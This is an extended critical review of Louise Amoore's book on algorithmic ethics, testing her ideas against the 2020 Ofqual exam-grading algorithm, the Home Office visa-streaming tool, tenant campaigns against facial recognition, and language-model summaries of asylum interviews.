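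Amoore's test case is Amazon's moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software. The company imposed the ban for a year in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and later extended it. The ban covered only one product and one kind of customer, and the technique of matching faces remained available to everyone else, so it would count as a clear success only if the companies were the main problem.

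Amoore's fieldwork supports her better than the moratorium does, because it shows that attribution doesn't require profit. The computer scientists she watched adjusting a border model worked in-house for the immigration authorities. They sold no adverts, and they would presumably have gone on scoring travellers if every large technology company had closed.

Even so, this doesn't answer Thornton's doubt. If attribution extends well beyond the companies, resisting it is harder than she supposed. Companies can also be pressured in a way that a "regime of recognition" can't. Bad publicity, for example, led the social media companies to cut off Geofeedia. That was a small victory, and the gatekeepers could have reversed it, but it came from pressure on the proprietors Thornton has in mind.

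### Style or method

Straube asks how much of Amoore's play on double meanings is writing style and how much is a deliberate method. Besides "weight" and "wait", he notices that she links "error" with "errant" and with travelling, and that she moves between the senses of "bias", "stream" and "attribution". He mostly admires the results. He added his own associations in the margins, including the "blame" command, which shows who wrote each line of code in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code.

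Amoore calls it a method, though one she says she rarely reflects on, and says it carries a risk. She looks for situations that unsettle her. For example, her surprise at how computer scientists used "bias" led her to ask how the word had come to mean "not neutral" in her own discipline. She told Johns that she also juxtaposes things that don't usually belong together. One example is the radio-frequency identification chip, which Accenture put into border-crossing cards for the US Department of Homeland Security and the artist Meghan Trainor put inside handcrafted objects. Amoore suggests that people who would never look twice at the card encounter the chip differently in the artwork.

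The method works well for finding questions, and Amoore learned something by noticing the two uses of "bias", but it is less reliable for proving anything. The pun on "weight" and "wait" is an accident of English that disappears in French or German. A fair check is to replace the ambiguous word with two plain ones and see whether the argument still holds. The central idea of the last chapter passes, because "no list of features exhausts a person" makes sense without wordplay. "No one can say who wrote the algorithm" is a separate claim that needs its own evidence, and the word "unattributable" makes it easy to mistake one claim for the other.

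## What the strategies ask of people who contest algorithms

Amoore doesn't tell her readers what to do. "I did not map out a political project", she said of the book in the UNSW Centre for Ideas conversation with Fleur Johns. She hoped people would find their own uses for her ideas, and artists have written to her about objects they are building to show how fragile an algorithm's output is. She also dislikes the role British ministers and research funders give the humanities, in which scientists build the models and then invite philosophers and lawyers to write the rules.

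Readers therefore have to infer from her examples how the strategies work in practice. Two of these examples come from Britain in August 2020. Teenagers rejected an exam-grading algorithm outright, and campaigners took the Home Office to court over a tool that sorted visa applications partly by nationality. Both groups won within two weeks of each other.

### The exam grades of 2020

The government cancelled that summer's exams in March because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, had to find another way to grade A levels, which most students take at 18 and universities use for admissions. It explained its method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Teachers estimated the grade each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. Their estimates would have raised the share of A* grades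 from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%.

Ofqual therefore used a statistical model to set most grades. The model started from the grades of earlier students in the same subject at the same school. It adjusted them if that year's students had done better or worse in previous exams than the earlier students had. The exam boards then assigned the resulting grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

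In one of Ofqual's worked examples, a school had 89 students in a subject over three years, of whom 17 achieved an A or A* and 21 a B. If 30 students with similar earlier results were due to sit the exam in 2020, about six would receive an A or A* and the next seven a B. The student ranked eighth would receive a B even if her teacher had estimated an A. Her own work would help decide her rank, but the number of A grades available would depend mostly on the results of students who had already left. After a consultation, Ofqual had also decided not to allow for a school's improving results, because it saw a risk of unfairness.

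Ofqual's report sets out a stricter rule for small classes than the one Amoore described to Johns. She said that schools with fewer than 20 students in a subject used teachers' grades instead of the model's, which inflated results at private schools with small classes. Ofqual based the rule on *n*, the harmonic mean of that year's entry and the entry over the earlier years, an average that stays close to the smaller number. If *n* was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. If it was above 15, the model alone set the grades. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − *n*)/10.

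| Students in 2020 | Students over three earlier years | *n* | Weight on teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 30% |
| 12 | 36 | 18 | 0% |

A class of 12 could therefore receive grades that took no account of its teachers' estimates. Ofqual had simulated limits of 10 and 20 before it settled on 5 and 15. Amoore is still right that small groups gained. In a simulation that assumed teachers estimated generously, the rule raised the share of A* grades above the model's prediction by 12.8 percentage points in classical Greek and 7.8 in Latin, compared with 0.57 across all A levels. Private schools teach both subjects more often than state schools do. But Polish, which few people would call a private-school subject, gained 10.6 points.

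Students marched with placards that read "Fuck the Algorithm", and the government gave way on 17 August (Ofqual, *Letter to Heads of Centre*, 2020). Two days later *The Guardian* published Amoore's article "Why 'Ditch the algorithm' is the future of political protest" (Progressive Geographies, 2020). In her reply in the review forum, Amoore cites the article to illustrate the kind of resistance she has in mind, which locates the harm "in the inference of futures that deny personhood and potentiality". She told Johns that the students objected to having their potential treated as calculable, and that they hadn't asked anyone to adjust the algorithm or make it fairer.

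A placard is weak evidence for that reading. Kolkman (2020), in *F\*\*k the algorithm?*, sees the same protest as the arrival of a "critical audience", whose scrutiny could counter bias more effectively than efforts to make algorithms explainable. In his account, the protesters help to improve algorithms. Chaddah (2020), in *The Exam Result Algorithm Didn’t Treat Young People With Contempt*, blamed the government and the class system, and wrote that "the problem was not the algorithm". Probably some students held each of these views, and many mainly wanted the university places they had just lost.

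Ofqual's own check for bias supports Amoore better than the placards do. The regulator found no evidence that its process had introduced bias, and concluded that the method would not make existing inequalities in attainment worse. But a model that reproduces last year's inequalities passes that test, so the test couldn't detect the grievance of a talented student at a school with poor past results.

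Ofqual had a serious argument for some standardisation. Without it, two equally good students, perhaps competing for the same university place, could receive different grades because one school had estimated more generously. Amoore doesn't say how universities should have chosen between them. Ofqual conceded that some students would believe they'd have done better in an exam, and added, "We will never know." An ordinary exam also reduces a student to a letter, but she can still influence the result on the day.

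In the end, each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Teachers' grades could replace lower calculated grades so quickly because the exam boards already held the teachers' estimates. Refusing an algorithm's output outright is much harder for people who need a decision and have no other source for one.

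Amoore points out that the exam algorithm involved no machine learning. She calls it "old fashioned" and rules-based, and says this allowed teachers and computer scientists to work out, to an extent, who it disadvantaged. So the harm she describes can occur without a neural network. Amoore considers transparency insufficient, but it was useful in this case because anyone with Ofqual's report could check how much a teacher's estimate counted in a class of 12.

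### The visa tool and its replacement

The Home Office's streaming tool gave each visa application a red, amber or green rating. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged it with help from Foxglove, a legal campaign group. Amoore told Johns that they succeeded in having some of the input data removed, including nationality. She calls such action "necessary, but it's insufficient", because a model can learn to discriminate in other ways. For example, governments want to use machine learning to detect sham marriages, and a model might treat the customs of one community as signs of a sham. Deleting the nationality field wouldn't prevent that, or stop the system from judging applicants by other people's data.

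The challengers had argued something close to Amoore's case. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) reports their argument that the tool discriminated by race, in breach of the Equality Act 2010. They also called it irrational because it created a feedback loop, in which officials refused more applicants from "suspect" nationalities and the refusals then justified keeping those nationalities on the list. This is the second half of the double foreclosure, in which an output shapes the future it predicts, in a form that a judge could rule on.

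No judge had to rule, because the Home Office wrote on 3 August that it would discontinue the tool "pending a redesign" (Statewatch, *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*). It told BBC News that it did not accept Foxglove's description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people". The campaigners therefore won more than Amoore says, since the Home Office dropped the whole tool, but nationality later came back into use.

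The replacement, described in the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023), sorts visitor visa applications into complex and non-complex. The guidance calls the features the system looks for "person-centric attributes". The system first compares an application with risk profiles, which are combinations of attributes that officials associate with abuse of the visa rules. In the guidance's example, earlier applicants of a certain nationality who worked for a particular employer had submitted forged bank statements. An honest first-time applicant with the same nationality and employer then faces extra checks because of those forgeries.

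If no profile matches, the system checks for one strong attribute, such as a criminal record or a history of obeying earlier visa terms. If it finds none, it checks for at least three of nine weaker favourable attributes, one of which officials must be able to verify easily. Junior caseworkers handle the non-complex applications and can grant a visa but not refuse one. More senior caseworkers decide the rest. Officials may use nationality as a factor if a minister has authorised it and data support the link.

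EIN reported that the borders inspector found the new system mostly working well. The Home Office decided in 2023 to make it permanent. *Complexity application routing solution (family reunion protection)* (2025) describes a similar method that officials were using by April 2025 to sort family reunion applications.

The minister Seema Malhotra told Parliament in October 2024 that neither the old tool nor its replacement used AI (*Visas*). Amoore called the challenge insufficient because a learning model would infer race from other data. Her reason therefore doesn't fit this case, where a minister could bring nationality back simply by authorising it. Amoore was still right that the challenge was insufficient, but the explanation is political and has little to do with how models learn.

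The lawsuit was worthwhile. Officials now have to support each risk profile with statistics and an equality assessment, and caseworkers must not base their decisions on the sorting. The guidance is public, although the Home Office has removed the lists of single attributes. In Amoore's terms, campaigners have a partial account of the system. Johns usefully explained "insufficient" by saying that a legal victory can leave people feeling that justice is done, whereas political movements have to keep trying one entry point after another.

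Systems closer to the ones Amoore worries about have spread elsewhere in the Home Office. In *Automated Discrimination*, Chiusi (2026) reports that officials are testing or using AI to estimate asylum seekers' ages, summarise their interviews and prioritise immigration cases. The campaign group that published his research complains in *AI being embedded across immigration system in ‘near total secrecy’* (2026) that officials routinely cite national security when refusing information requests.

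Kapadia (2025), in *Immigration AI in 2025*, cites a report in *The Guardian* that officials using the tool for prioritising cases must write an explanation if they reject its recommendation, but can accept it by clicking a single button. Campaigners could demand that officials give reasons for accepting as well. Amoore finds modest rules of this kind insufficient, but this one would build some of the hesitation she wants into the procedure.

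### Tenants in Brooklyn and managers at Amazon

Erin McElroy, a researcher who co-founded a project that maps evictions, reviewed the book for Society and Space. She found that it "often reads a world apart" from the demands of people who organise against harmful technology. As a counterexample, she describes the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, who organised and stopped their landlord from installing facial recognition. McElroy says she learned a great deal from them, and suggests that a cloud ethics, or perhaps a "cloud justice", should start from the tactics of people who have already kept such systems out.

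The tenants didn't need Amoore's philosophy, but their actions resemble what she admires in the exam protests. They wanted no facial recognition in the building, so a more accurate system wouldn't have met their demand. They also had advantages that a visa applicant lacks. The system wasn't yet in place, the neighbours could meet in person, and one landlord could cancel it. Tracing the algorithm to its many scattered authors, as Amoore does, would have been little use to them and might have given the landlord an excuse.

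Amoore could have helped with the next question of how to oppose the technique beyond one building, because defeating it there leaves it available for every other. The tenants might reasonably reply that protecting their own homes was enough for one campaign.

Workplaces pose a different difficulty because managers have to keep making decisions. Wanjun Lei and Guillermo Moya Rosado, two master's students at Copenhagen Business School, wrote *For cloud ethics* about Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which marked women down. They admit that their approach "leaves us with nothing clear regarding organizational practice" and that readers may dismiss it as academic hairsplitting. They also find it ironic that the approach weakens their initial accusation that managers exploited the biases of algorithms. If decisions emerge from a network of people and machines, it becomes hard to say that the managers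 exploited anything.

They do make one suggestion, based on Amoore's idea of "risky speech". Scientists and managers could keep disputing an algorithm's reliability at every stage of its use and publish reports on its malfunctions. This is concrete enough for a company to adopt immediately, but it's close to ordinary accountability and depends on employees who are willing to speak. Amazon's developers questioned the hiring project internally, but they stayed anonymous when the story became public. An ethics that relies on risky speech needs rules that specify who will protect the speaker.

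In her reply in the forum, Amoore refers to McElroy's review and says that people ask her about resistance more than anything else. She hopes that resistance can multiply once accountability and transparency are no longer the only frame, and she accepts that political moments "may have no clear path ahead". That is reasonable for a theorist who wants to leave decisions to the people affected. But the tenants and the students won with demands that somebody in authority could carry out by a certain date. Amoore's ideas are more useful for judging a proposed remedy than for designing one, because they prompt campaigners to ask whether the remedy would leave the prediction itself in place.

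### From scores to generated text

Amoore published the book two and a half years before ChatGPT, and most of her examples end in a score, a match or a ranking. Duke University Press quotes several contributors to a later forum in the journal *Political Geography* who think the book has aged well. Elke Schwarz writes that it "presciently thematizes questions" that have since become more pertinent. Gillian Rose values its argument that AI is provisional, and takes seriously the idea that machine learning is as much fabulation as technique. A publisher has reason to select praise, but the book does discuss language models. In a passage that Pip Thornton quotes in the review forum, Amoore says they are "inferring future worlds from their exposure to text" (p. 89).

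A language model generates text by calculating a probability for each possible next piece of a word, choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Each choice discards alternatives, so Amoore's account of many possibilities reduced to one fits the mechanism quite literally. The discarded alternatives are unusually easy to recover, because anyone can run the same request again and get a different answer, whereas a traveller flagged at a border cannot rerun the algorithm that flagged them.

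The rest of her argument applies only to some uses of chatbots. When someone asks for a draft of a birthday speech, no institution is judging anyone, and the speaker can throw the draft away. The model hasn't closed off anyone's future, although its training on millions of other people's sentences raises questions about authorship.

Synthetic data are a harder case. Amoore told Johns that Ben Jacobsen, a researcher on her team, was studying algorithms that produce such data to train other algorithms. She disagrees with the view, which is common, that this is low-stakes because it needs no real individuals. A border agency could train a model on invented travellers and use it to score real ones. The applicant would still be judged by the attributes of others, but those others would never have existed, so none of them could object that the agency had misused their data.

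The asylum interviews that Chiusi mentions are probably the clearest case where the argument still holds. Suppose a woman says that soldiers came to her house twice, and that the second time they asked for her brother by name. An automatic summary might record only that soldiers visited the house. That summary is true and contains no score, but the details it omits could show that the soldiers were looking for her family in particular. A caseworker who reads only the summary won't know to ask about them.

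Her lawyer would have no threshold or nationality field to challenge, but could ask for the full transcript and have the same system summarise the interview ten times. If the brother appears in six of the summaries, the caseworker can see that it was a matter of chance whether the one in the file mentioned him.
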